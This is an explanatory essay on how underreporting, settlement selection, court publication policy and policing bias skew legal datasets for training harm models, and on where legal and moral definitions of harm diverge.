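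Hospitals reported few of the captured events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, and they reported 5. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals also reported 7 others voluntarily, for a total of 12 of the original 266 events, or 4.5%. Maxwell notes that this count excludes reports to patient safety organisations, but federal law keeps those confidential, so a dataset builder normally couldn't obtain them. Nursing homes may be little better. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, they failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay.

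### Guilty pleas

Even when prosecutors charge someone, trials are rare in U.S. federal courts. In fiscal year 2025, 97.7% of the 66,662 cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* ended in a guilty plea. The figures cover only sentenced defendants, so they exclude acquittals.

A guilty plea still produces a record with a named offence, but the record is less detailed than one from a trial. No witness is cross-examined, and no judge or jury weighs competing accounts. The two sides have often agreed on the description of the facts. Prosecutors may also drop or reduce a charge in return for the plea, in which case the label is a lesser offence than the one the defendant committed.

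The proportion of cases that go to trial varies with the crime. Defendants pleaded guilty in 99.7% of immigration cases but only 74.8% of murder cases, presumably because someone facing decades in prison has less to lose from a trial. Immigration cases outnumbered murder cases by 62 to one overall, but the 1,563 trials included 102 for murder and 75 for immigration offences. Someone who built a dataset only from trials would conclude that murder was more common than immigration offences.

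### Why settled cases differ from litigated ones

Civil disputes can end in a settlement, which usually leaves no public finding about what anyone did. Many victims never take legal action at all. American researchers in the 1980s estimated that less than a tenth of the victims of medical malpractice or defective products did. When victims do sue, the two sides decide which cases a court will rule on, and Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that their choices follow a pattern.

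Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model. Imagine all disputes on a line, ordered by how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The court will find for the plaintiff in every case beyond a certain point on this line. Both parties know where that point is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, and their errors follow a normal distribution. From these estimates, the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at *P*ₚ, while the defendant puts her chance at *P*_d. They go to trial if

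*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *J* is the sum at stake, *C* is what the trial would cost both sides together and *S* is what settling would cost them.

If a claim is for $100,000, a trial costs $30,000 and a settlement costs $10,000, then settling saves $20,000, or 20% of the claim. The parties therefore settle unless the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks her case lies exactly on the legal boundary and the defendant places it one standard error lower, they estimate her chance at 50% and 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the conduct was flagrant, she might place the case three standard errors beyond the boundary and he might place it two beyond. They still disagree by one standard error, but their estimates are now 99.9% and 97.7%, so they settle because the gap is only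 about 2 points.

If this is right, published civil judgments contain too many borderline cases and too few flagrant ones. A harm model that uses them would be trained on many examples on which informed people disagreed, and on fewer of the obvious wrongs that should be easiest to classify.

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction was that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard, provided that both sides had equal amounts at stake and could predict the outcome accurately. The win rate could not then be used to estimate how often defendants in general had broken the law. Most studies have found win rates other than 50%, although Joel Waldfogel found rates close to it where trials were rare. Priest and Klein also assumed that 99% of American cases settle. The true settlement rate is nearer two-thirds, because judges decide many cases without a trial, and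 in other countries it is often 20% or lower. Klerman and Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that the selection is therefore only partial, and win rates can still carry some information.

The best direct test comes from David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts review the files of malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Of the claims in which the experts found a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. If there were 1,000 claims of each kind, 100 with an error and 230 without would reach trial, so claims with an error would make up half of all claims but only 30% of trials. A model builder who relied on the trials would therefore underestimate how often injured patients had suffered a medical error.

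Other evidence is mixed. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, used English private prosecutions from a period when juries gave verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled. According to Klerman and Lee, juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. They may have swapped guilty and not guilty, because later in the same essay they describe the success rate at trial in these cases as low, but the difference between the two groups is large either way. However, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that the average settlement in New York was very close to the average judgment, and that settlements and judgments had similar distributions.

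A builder can't tell from theory alone which way a particular collection is biased. Gelbach (2016) showed that a generalised version of the Priest–Klein model can reproduce the pattern of trials and settlements from any other model of litigation, if the stakes and costs vary enough between cases. The builder also needs a sample of settled disputes from the same area of law, which confidentiality clauses often make hard to get.

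### What courts choose to publish

A written judgment can still be missing from the data if the court does not publish it. Technical failures explain part of the gap in the Slovak collection, but China Judgments Online, the source of CAIL2018, omits some cases because of deliberate decisions. The Supreme People's Court opened the site to judgments from across the country in 2014. Its rules excluded some types from early on, including crimes by minors, divorce cases and most cases that ended in mediation. Domestic violence that comes up only in a divorce case is therefore missing from the site.

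The number of judgments published each year then fell by more than two-thirds between 2020 and 2023. In late 2023 the Supreme People's Court, citing concerns such as privacy, told lower courts to put their judgments into a new database that only court staff can search. In 2024 it opened a public library of cases selected to guide judges. These cases may be well reasoned, but because they are selected, they are a poor measure of how often anything happens.

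Chinese courts also removed judgments they had already published. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) used their own copy of 42 million cases made public between 2014 and 2018 to check which criminal cases had since disappeared. They conclude that several worries probably motivated the deletions, including worries about the courts' image, the exposure of social problems and copycat crimes. These worries depend on what a case contains, so the deletions are unlikely to be random.

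CAIL2018 dates from before most of this decline. A team that repeated its method today would get a different mix of crimes, even if people in China had committed the same ones. A builder who merged old and new downloads could also mistake a change in publication policy for a change in crime. Keeping an archived copy of each judgment with its download date would at least make the difference visible.

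### Too many records where the police look hardest

Some harms are over-recorded in certain places. People rarely report their own drug use to the police, so where drug offences are recorded depends largely on where officers search. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined what happens when a model learns from such records. They compared the drug offences that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a simulated population of the city and a national health survey. The estimated users were spread across Oakland, but the arrests clustered in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, which had about 200 times as many arrests as areas outside the clusters.

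Lum and Isaac then applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, to these records. For each day of 2011, the algorithm chose where police should patrol. It would have sent them to the same neighbourhoods again, and Black residents would have been in its target areas at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey implied similar drug use in both groups. In a further simulation, the extra patrols discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Those discoveries went back into the data, and the algorithm then assigned increasingly high probabilities of crime to the places it had already chosen.

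PredPol replied that its software did not use drug offences and relied on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves. That is a fair objection to reading the study as a description of the product, but the problem remains for anyone who builds a dataset from drug arrests. The health survey is also an imperfect measure for comparison because it records drug use, while the police may respond to street dealing and complaints from neighbours. Both could differ between neighbourhoods with equal numbers of drug users.

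*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports a field experiment in Los Angeles. Police patrolled places picked by an algorithm on randomly chosen days and places picked by human analysts on other days. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. This suggests that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did, but it can't show that either was unbiased, because the analysts also worked from police data.

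Records based on victims' reports can mislead too. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using local survey data on how often victims in each district go to the police. A prediction model that learned only from victims' reports directed too much police attention to some districts and too little to others.

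*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the feedback with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a district. The police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back, along with another of the same colour if they discover a crime. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. The fair division of patrols would be nearly equal, but in the long run almost all the balls will be B's, because every discovery there makes another visit more likely.

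The remedy is a form of inverse weighting. If district B gets 80% of the patrols, the police add a new ball for only 20% of the crimes they discover there, and for 80% of those they discover in A. Per hundred patrols, this adds 80 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 1.76 balls for B and 20 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.60 for A, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10. The correction requires knowing where the patrols were sent, which the police know but someone who downloads the arrest records years later usually doesn't.

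Some police records describe crimes that never happened. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, looked at 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or otherwise unlawful policing. In nine of them, they found that data from the unlawful period could have reached the prediction system. They worked from public documents and often couldn't confirm which data a system had used, so the study establishes a risk more than a measured effect. A harm model trained on such data could learn from false labels. If an officer plants drugs on someone, for example, the arrest record attributes an offence to the wrong person. Weighting records by the inverse of the recording rate makes this worse, because at a rate of 5% each false record counts as 20 offences.

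### When the correction fails

Inverse weights require a recording rate for each kind of harm, and even a large national survey may not give a stable one. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated share of rapes and sexual assaults reported to the police roughly halved, while the share of robberies reported rose by almost three-quarters. Victims' behaviour probably did not change that much in a year. The 2024 estimates use half the usual sample, and relatively few people in any sample have suffered either crime.

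Applying the 2023 reporting rates to the 2024 reports would make the ratio of robberies to rapes and sexual assaults less accurate. The 132,000 reported rapes and sexual assaults would become 288,000, and the 471,000 reported robberies would become 1.1 million. The ratio would rise from 3.6 to one to 3.9 to one, while the survey's ratio is 1.1 to one. Averaging the rates over several years would be safer. A builder could also train the model once with the highest plausible rate and once with the lowest, and see whether its answers change. For the hospital events, that would mean weights of 2.0 and 2.9.

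For many harms, no survey exists, but a builder with two separate lists of the same kind of event can sometimes estimate the total from their overlap. If a hospital's incident system has 60 events, its patient complaints describe 40, and 12 appear in both, the incident system recorded 12 of the 40 events patients complained about, or 30%. If it also recorded 30% of all other events, there were 200 in total. This estimate assumes the lists are independent, but an event obvious enough for a patient to complain about is probably also easier for staff to notice, in which case the true total would be higher than 200. An audit of randomly chosen cases, like the one by HHS OIG, avoids that assumption but costs much more.

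Weighting cannot help if the recording rate is zero. A collection that excludes crimes by minors has no such cases to weight, so the builder has to find another source or tell users that the training data contains none. A very low rate causes nearly the same problem. If 200 events a year leave 10 records, a weight of 20 restores the total, but the model still trains on only 10 distinct cases, and anything unusual in one of them counts 20 times.

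Underreporting causes the most trouble when the share of events reported depends on who was involved. Tapp and Coen found that the police heard of 21.9% of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17 and 57.6% of those against people aged 65 or over. The younger group suffered about four times as many violent crimes per person as the older group (29.3 and 7.5 per 1,000 people), but only about one and a half times as many that were known to the police (6.4 and 4.3 per 1,000).

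Weighting every record by the overall rate of 47.9% would give 13.4 for the teenagers and 9.0 for the older group. The teenagers' figure is still less than half of what it should be, while the older group's is too high. The type of violence does not seem to explain this difference, because simple assault made up about 70% of the crimes in both groups. The builder would need separate rates for each age group, and perhaps for each combination of age, crime and relationship to the offender. But surveys often have too few respondents to estimate rates for such small groups, and many judgments omit the details needed to assign a case to one.

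### Base rates and clear cases

These gaps do the most damage to a harm model's estimates of base rates, meaning how common each harm is. In the example with recording rates of 50% and 5%, suppose a new description fits both harms equally well. The true odds are even. A model that has learned the proportions in the records will put the odds at ten to one in favour of the well-recorded harm, giving the other a probability of only 9%.

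If the description fits the poorly recorded harm 1,000 times better than the other, the correct probability is 99.9%. The model trained on the records starts from odds of ten to one against, ends at 100 to one in favour, and gives 99.0%, so it still recognises the case easily. This calculation assumes that recorded events of each kind resemble the unrecorded ones and that the model had enough examples to learn what the harm looks like.

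Something similar holds when unrecorded harms end up in the training data labelled "not harmful", as they may when a builder treats every unflagged hospital stay as safe. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that if every harmful case has the same chance *r* of getting its label, whatever its features, then a well-trained model outputs

*P*(recorded) = *r* × *P*(harmful)

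The model's scores are too low, but they still rank the cases correctly. If hospitals record 35% of harm events, even an unmistakable one scores only 0.35. A program that flags scores above 0.5 would flag nothing, but a safety team that reads the 200 highest-scoring cases would read the same ones as if every event had been recorded.

A model can rank events in the wrong order when *r* varies. Suppose a hospital records 30% of surgical harm and 60% of medication harm. A surgical event that was certainly harmful would score 0.30, below a medication event with a 60% chance of being harmful, which would score 0.36. The rate can also vary between groups of people, so a model trained on police reports could rank an assault on a teenager below a less certain assault on a pensioner. A model trained on Oakland's drug arrests could treat the name of a neighbourhood as evidence of an offence. Average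 accuracy may hide both errors, particularly if the test cases come from the same records. The builder would need test cases from another source, with results reported separately for each group.

Missing records probably matter least for violent crimes with plain facts. A model doesn't need a complete count of stabbings to learn that stabbing someone is harmful. Missing records matter more for civil wrongs, because the parties tend to settle the plainest cases, and a model trained on judgments may have seen few of them. Complaints from cases that later settled could supply some of the missing examples, although they give only the plaintiff's side.

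## Where legal and moral definitions of harm part

Even if the records had an entry for every theft, beating and medication error, labels from statutes and verdicts would only show whether the law prohibits an act. Developers of harm models usually want to know whether the act wrongly hurts someone. The two definitions give the same result for most stabbings and burglaries, but they differ often enough that developers have to decide which one a model should learn. Several legal scholars think it should mainly learn the legal one.

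### The case for law

Nay argues that democratically made law is the most legitimate record of a society's values that a computer can read. He concedes that it partly reflects who has held power and omits many values people hold, so he claims only that the alternatives are worse. A developer who builds "ethics" into a system has to pick a theory, and philosophers have never agreed on one. People who reject the theory have no reason to accept its results, and it has no procedure for revision when moral views change, whereas legislatures routinely amend statutes. Polls of ordinary moral opinion avoid the choice of theory, but Nay thinks they become outdated almost immediately. He also argues that because companies fear fines and lawsuits, a law-abiding system is easier to sell to them than one that follows a moral theory at their expense.

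Kolt and colleagues put more weight on the law's detail. In its specification, a company may tell a model to be fair and add a few short scenarios. Courts have had to work out what fairness requires of an employer or a trustee, in disputes where each side had strong reason to attack the other's reading, and they often had to explain their decisions. The law also has methods for weighing conflicting values, which developers' specifications have mostly lacked.

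*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes how a judge decides a case that no rule clearly covers. The judge starts with the statute or constitution, then looks for earlier decisions and the pattern behind them. If two readings fit the pattern equally well, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and later judges can draw on her reasons. A harm model could treat an unfamiliar event in a similar way. If it had no example of a delivery robot blocking a wheelchair ramp, it could compare the event with cases about parked cars, then check it against the purpose of the rule on ramps.

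Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, adds that law is easier to learn than ethics because it supplies a huge number of worked examples and because lawyers agree more about legality than people do about morality. As evidence of this agreement, he cites figures showing that American appeal courts uphold over 90% of the district court decisions they review. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeal courts defer to trial courts on the facts and on many discretionary rulings, and so uphold many decisions they might not have made themselves. People with legal training can also disagree widely about legality, as Korre and colleagues' annotators did over Greek hate speech law.

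The argument from legitimacy also depends on whose law is used. Kolt and colleagues limit it to democracies under the rule of law. The CAIL2018 cases come from Chinese courts, so a developer who trains on them can still cite the data's detail and quantity as advantages, but not democratic consent.

Kolt and colleagues, who advocate using law to guide AI, call it a "lower bound", meaning that compliance with the law is necessary for safe and ethical AI but other approaches are needed too. Boeglin suggests that a system could go further by looking for the moral principles behind legal rules, switching to an ethical theory where the rules don't cover a case, or deferring to the person it works for. Deferring makes sense for an assistant that books hotels, but it is less useful for a harm model, which may have to judge a request from the person it would defer to.

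### Harm as a wrongful setback to interests

Comparing legal and moral harm requires an account of moral harm. Legal philosophers most often start from Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), which asks what conduct a liberal state may punish. For Feinberg, a person has an interest in whatever they have a stake in, such as their health, savings or reputation. Conduct harms another person, in the sense that could justify punishment, only if it both sets back that person's interests and wrongs them, meaning that it violates their rights without justification or excuse.

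A burglar both harms and wrongs his victim, but an act can do one without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an existing bakery may ruin that bakery, but she has not wronged its owner. A man who breaks his promise to drive a friend to the airport wrongs the friend, but does the friend no harm if the missed plane crashes.

Feinberg's account is attractive to model builders because it splits one vague label into two questions: whether someone's interests were set back, and whether the setback violated their rights. Annotators can often answer the first from the description. The second is harder because the definition does not settle which rights people have, so two annotators could agree on every injury and loss in a dataset and still disagree on many of the labels.

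### Six kinds of mismatch

Some illegal acts hurt nobody. A driver who runs a red light at three in the morning on an empty road breaks the law but sets back no one's interests. The best defence of the legal label is that it describes a class of acts. Drivers sometimes misjudge whether a road is empty, so running red lights is dangerous on average even if this instance was not. The defence is weaker for rules whose purpose is not safety. In England, a large supermarket that sells milk at eight on a Sunday evening commits an offence, but the people the rule protects, such as shop workers and small competitors, may not notice. Boeglin points out that nobody could obey all the hundreds of thousands of American legal provisions, and suggests that AI systems concentrate on laws that carry meaningful penalties and that the authorities regularly enforce. A dataset builder could filter offences the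 same way.

Some serious harms are lawful. In July 2017, five teenagers in Cocoa, Florida, filmed Jamel Dunn drowning in a pond and mocked him instead of calling for help. Prosecutors concluded in 2018 that they could not charge the teenagers, because Florida law imposed no general duty to rescue a stranger. Most American states have no such duty. Defenders of the rule say a duty to rescue would be hard to limit, since a whole crowd may fail to help one person. But this gap between law and morality is more a feature of American law than of law in general. German and French law both punish people who fail to give help they could safely give, with up to one year in prison in Germany and up to five in France. Feinberg also thought the law could require easy rescues.

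Legal cut-offs cause a related problem. American federal law bans sexual images of anyone under 18, but Boeglin notes that such images do not become ethical the day after the person turns 18. He treats the age limit as an instruction to courts about when to convict, and the law's message to the public as being that sexual images of young people are wrong. A model that learned only the instruction to courts would rate the images as morally very different from one day to the next.

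Consent distinguishes a surgeon's cut from a mugger's. Legal and moral judgments agree about surgery but not always about other injuries. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the convictions of men who had injured one another during consensual sex, because consent was no defence to injuries of that kind. On Feinberg's view, an adult who freely consents is not wronged, so these men would not have harmed each other.

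Defences can also lead to the same verdict, "not guilty", for very different acts. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard is justified, because it was the right thing to do. A man who attacks a stranger during a psychotic episode may be excused, but what he did was still terrible for the victim. Law arguably distinguishes justifications from excuses more carefully than most collections of moral judgements do. But developers have to label the ground for acquittal separately from the verdict, and jury verdicts often don't reveal it.

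Some prosecutions end for procedural reasons. In 1998, California charged Marion Stogner with sexually abusing children between 1955 and 1973. The time limit for prosecution had long expired, but the state relied on a newer law that revived old cases. In 2003, the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the state could not do this. No court decided whether the abuse had happened. A program that labeled every case without a conviction "not harmful" would mislabel this one, but this is probably the easiest mismatch to fix. Courts normally give their reason when they rule on time limits or exclude evidence, so a dataset builder can mark the case as "no finding" and leave it out.

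**Unjust laws.** The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished anyone who hid an escaped slave with up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. A model that treated prohibited acts as harmful would label hiding the person as harm, when the harm lay in returning them to slavery. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned AI system clearly would not comply with laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority with too few votes to change it. A system that picks which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law, so they mention universal human rights as a possible standard for judging national laws. Boeglin argues that people should reform flawed laws for everyone rather than give AI a different set of rules. Reform is a reasonable answer for citizens of a working democracy,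 but slaves in 1850 had no vote, and reforming a law does not help a model that has learned from old judgments.

**Change across time and place.** Until 1991, English law did not normally count it as rape when a husband forced his wife to have sex. The rule rested on a treatise, published in 1736, in which the judge Matthew Hale claimed that a wife gave permanent consent when she married. The House of Lords ruled in *R v R* (1991) that the exemption was no longer part of the law. The same act could therefore be labelled "not rape" in a judgment from 1970 and "rape" in one from 1992, although the wife suffered equally in both. The date of the act does not always determine the label either, because the ruling in *R v R* applied to an attack the husband had committed in 1989.

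Nay sees such changes as a point in favour of law, because a system that follows the law updates along with it. That is true of a system that looks up the current rule, but a model trained on decades of judgments has learned both the old and the new labels. The old labels may be more numerous, so the builder would have to relabel or remove the older judgments. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the legal resources and tests behind such systems need regular updates.

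Laws also differ from place to place, so somebody has to choose which jurisdiction's law to use. It could be where the user is, where the developer or the servers are, or where the people affected live. Boeglin sees an advantage in adapting AI systems to local law, since this avoids imposing one country's values on everyone. But he admits that some countries embrace racial, religious or sex discrimination, and he worries that AI could absorb those values.

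### Worse off than what?

"Setback" implies a comparison, and philosophers usually compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If *w*(*a*) is how well the victim fares after the act *a*, and *w*(*b*) is how well the victim would have fared if the actor had done *b* instead, then

harm = max(0, *w*(*b*) − *w*(*a*))

If the act leaves the victim at 50 on some scale of well-being and the alternative would have left them at 80, the harm is 30. If the alternative would have been worse, the harm is zero.

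Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into what they call the first formal definition of harm based on causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how one event leads to another. Since nobody knows for certain what would have happened, they average over the possibilities:

*h* = Σ *P*(*y*\*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

Here *y* is the actual outcome and *U* is its value. Each *y*\* is an outcome that a chosen default action might have produced in the same case, and *P*(*y*\*) is its probability given everything that happened.

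An example like theirs shows why the comparison matters. Half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Drug B cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But if drug B kills at random, half of its victims would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while drug A harms nobody. A dataset that pairs each treatment with "survived" or "died" would give a model no basis for ranking drug A above drug B.

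Richens and colleagues show that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened must conflict with basic intuitions in some cases. They also propose that an AI system subtract expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the value it tries to maximise. They tested this method on drug doses, using a model learned from a randomised trial. It selected considerably less harmful doses than the standard method, and the treatment was no less effective.

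Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise is easiest when the alternative is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies computer systems that help an expert classify a case, for instance by narrowing down the possible answers. Under its definition, such a system does harm only when the expert would have been right alone and is wrong with its help. The user sets a limit on the average harm, and the method looks for settings that stay below it. The definition doesn't refer to rules or rights, so it covers the setback to interests in Feinberg's account of harm but not the wrong.

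Cases with two sufficient causes are a problem for the simple formula. Suppose Ann and Ben, unaware of each other, each put a lethal dose of the same poison in Carl's coffee, and Carl dies. If Ann had done nothing, Ben's dose would still have killed Carl, so *w*(*b*) equals *w*(*a*) and Ann's harm is zero. Ben's harm is zero for the same reason, so the formula implies that neither of them harmed Carl.

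Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm in terms of causation instead. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative outcome and below a default level of well-being. Their *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives three conditions for an act to cause an outcome. Both must have occurred, it must be possible to change the outcome by changing the act while holding some other facts as they actually were, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous.

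Holding facts fixed solves one version of the puzzle. Suppose Ann poisons Carl while Ben waits with a gun, ready to shoot if the poison fails. Ben never fires. On the simple formula, Ann again does no harm, because Ben would have shot Carl if she hadn't poisoned him. Under the causal definition, one may hold fixed the fact that Ben did not fire. Carl would then have lived without the poison, so the poison caused his death.

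If Ann and Ben each put a lethal dose in Carl's cup, he would survive only if both doses were removed. The definition therefore treats the two poisonings together as the cause, and neither of them alone. A builder could safely label the whole event as harmful but would need a further rule to label Ann's act by itself. Courts generally treat each act as a cause if it would have been sufficient by itself. They can be stricter when no act was clearly sufficient. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned a heroin dealer's heavier sentence for a user's death because the user had taken several drugs and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin.

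The default level deals with another objection. In an example from Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them for himself. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman harmed him according to the simple formula. Under the causal definition he did not, provided that Robin's default is a life without free golf clubs. The mathematics makes the default explicit, but someone still has to choose it. The teenagers in Cocoa harmed Jamel Dunn if the default includes help from passers-by; otherwise they merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues make a different objection to the causal definition, that it counts too many acts as harmful.

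### Which notion each record follows

Statutes, verdicts and incident reports each follow a different part of these definitions.

| Record | Setback to someone's interests | Wrong | Comparison with what would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Only where the offence requires a result, as homicide does | Yes, by the legislature's standard and for a whole class of acts | Only where causation is an element |
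| Verdict | Same as the statute, but for one case | Yes, after the court has considered any defences | Usually, where the offence requires a result |
| Incident report | Usually the main subject, though a near miss has none | Seldom | Often needed but rarely stated |

The last column matters most in hospitals, which missed some harm events because they were hard to tell apart from the underlying disease. Staff could see that a patient had got worse but not whether the patient would have got worse anyway. The same question arose about the cause of Charlene Murphey's death.

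Incident reports are therefore the best source of data on setbacks, and verdicts are the best source on wrongs. Feinberg's definition requires both, but no common type of record covers both for the same event. A dataset builder would have to link the incident report to the verdict, as one could in Murphey's case.

### Surveys of public judgement

In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, and John Darley, a psychologist, investigated how far American criminal law departs from ordinary moral views. In 18 studies, they gave Americans short stories about possible crimes and changed one detail at a time, such as how far a thief had got with his plan. Participants decided whether the person should be criminally liable and how much punishment he deserved, on a scale that ran up to life in prison and death. Robinson and Darley then compared the answers with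 the Model Penal Code and other American legal rules.

The Model Penal Code and participants' judgments often matched, but they differed in several areas that matter for training labels. The code treats a substantial step towards a crime as an attempt, and it punishes most attempts as severely as the finished crime. Participants gave little or no punishment until the offender was close to succeeding, and even then they gave less than for the finished crime. They were more lenient than the code towards people who used force to defend themselves or their property, but harsher towards bystanders, whom they would have punished mildly for failing to make an easy rescue. If public opinion is the standard, a harm model that learned from the code would judge early attempts too severely and bystanders too leniently.

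The samples were mostly small and all American, so the exact punishments mean little. The design is still worth copying for model builders, because changing a single detail shows which feature changed the answer.

Robinson and Robert Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), measured how much people agree with one another rather than with a legal code. Participants ranked 24 short descriptions of theft, fraud and violence by how much punishment the offender deserved. Kendall's W measures the agreement among such rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.95 for 64 people who took part in person and 0.88 for 246 online. For another 12 descriptions, on subjects such as drugs and prostitution, it was only about 0.5.

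An agreement of 0.95 is remarkable, but agreeing was fairly easy because the 24 descriptions ran from petty theft to brutal killing, and nearly everyone can put those in order. A ranking also doesn't measure how much punishment people think each crime deserves. Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, in *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013), found that people who agreed on the order of crimes still disagreed considerably about the amount. Researchers could therefore use ranking surveys to check the order of severity weights taken from criminal sentences, but not their size.

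Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman raised a more basic objection in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2010). They say the descriptions leave nothing to argue about, because the reader already knows that the man stole the radio or meant to kill. In real disputes, people disagree about what happened and what it meant, often along cultural lines. The three had earlier shown about 1,350 Americans the video of a police chase that ended when an officer rammed the fleeing car and left the driver paralysed. The US Supreme Court had ruled in the driver's case, *Scott v. Harris* (2007), that no reasonable jury could deny he was a serious danger. Most viewers agreed that the officer's force was justified, but a substantial minority did not, and viewers' race, income and political outlook helped to predict which side they took.

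People agree about theft and assault once the facts are plain, but disagree when the facts are open to interpretation. A harm model will have to handle both kinds of case, and a high score on clear descriptions of core crimes would be very weak evidence of how it handles a fight in which both sides claim self-defence.

### Possible remedies

Training on the law of several jurisdictions would expose some local peculiarities. If Florida permits what Germany and France punish, the builder learns that the label is in dispute and can send the case to a human. But agreement between legal systems is weak evidence that a label is right when they copied from one another. In 1970, England, Canada, Australia, India and every American state exempted husbands from the charge of raping their wives, at least in most circumstances. Comparing their laws would have shown no dispute, but adding Sweden, which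 had made marital rape a crime in 1965, would have revealed one. Builders should therefore prefer data from a few unrelated legal traditions to data from many related ones.

There is no direct evidence for this remedy. *Context Reasoner* used a dataset that combined European and American law, but the rules covered different subjects, so no act was labelled under both. Korre and colleagues' hate speech labels cover three countries, but the annotators disagreed too much about each law for the labels to show how the laws differ. A useful experiment would have lawyers from several countries label the same descriptions, then check whether unanimous labels match public judgement better than any one country's labels do.

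Another option is a model with two outputs, one for legality in a named place and year and one for moral harm. For the drowning in Cocoa, it might give a 3% probability that the bystanders broke Florida law and a 95% probability that they acted wrongly. A single output would be misleading about either the law or the morality. This remedy has the best indirect support, because Robinson and Darley found that the two judgements differ in regular ways, which a model could learn. Experiments on labelling also show that annotators answer factual and normative questions differently, so it is risky to use one label for both.

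The drawback is that somebody has to supply the moral labels, and Nay's criticism of surveys applies fully to them. The law may also influence the labels. Boeglin cites Bert Huang's *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), which indicates that an act's legality affects how people judge its morality. Annotators should therefore not be told whether an act is legal before they judge it, though they will often know. Where opinion is divided, storing the share of people who call an act wrong would represent their views more accurately than a majority label.

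A simpler design would treat the law as a lower bound and flag any act that is illegal or that another test finds harmful. This handles lawful harms well, because the other test can flag them even when the law does not. But the other test can't remove a flag the law has added, so the design does not correct for laws that forbid too much. Such a model, trained on American law in 1850, would flag a family that hid an escaped slave, even if the other test found no harm. Kolt and colleagues accept that breaking the law is sometimes right and want AI systems to disobey laws of this sort, so even on their view the lower bound needs exceptions.

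Boeglin's filter, which keeps laws that carry real penalties and that the authorities enforce, would not supply those exceptions. It would remove the Sunday milk law but keep the Fugitive Slave Act, which the federal government enforced. A better-supported filter would keep only violence, theft and fraud, the offences on which Robinson and Kurzban found that people agree. For these offences, legal labels give a fairly safe minimum for what counts as harm, once the builder has accounted for defences, consent and old exemptions. For drugs, prostitution and most regulatory offences, the surveys give no reason to assume that "illegal" means "harmful", so a builder would need separate evidence of who is hurt and how.
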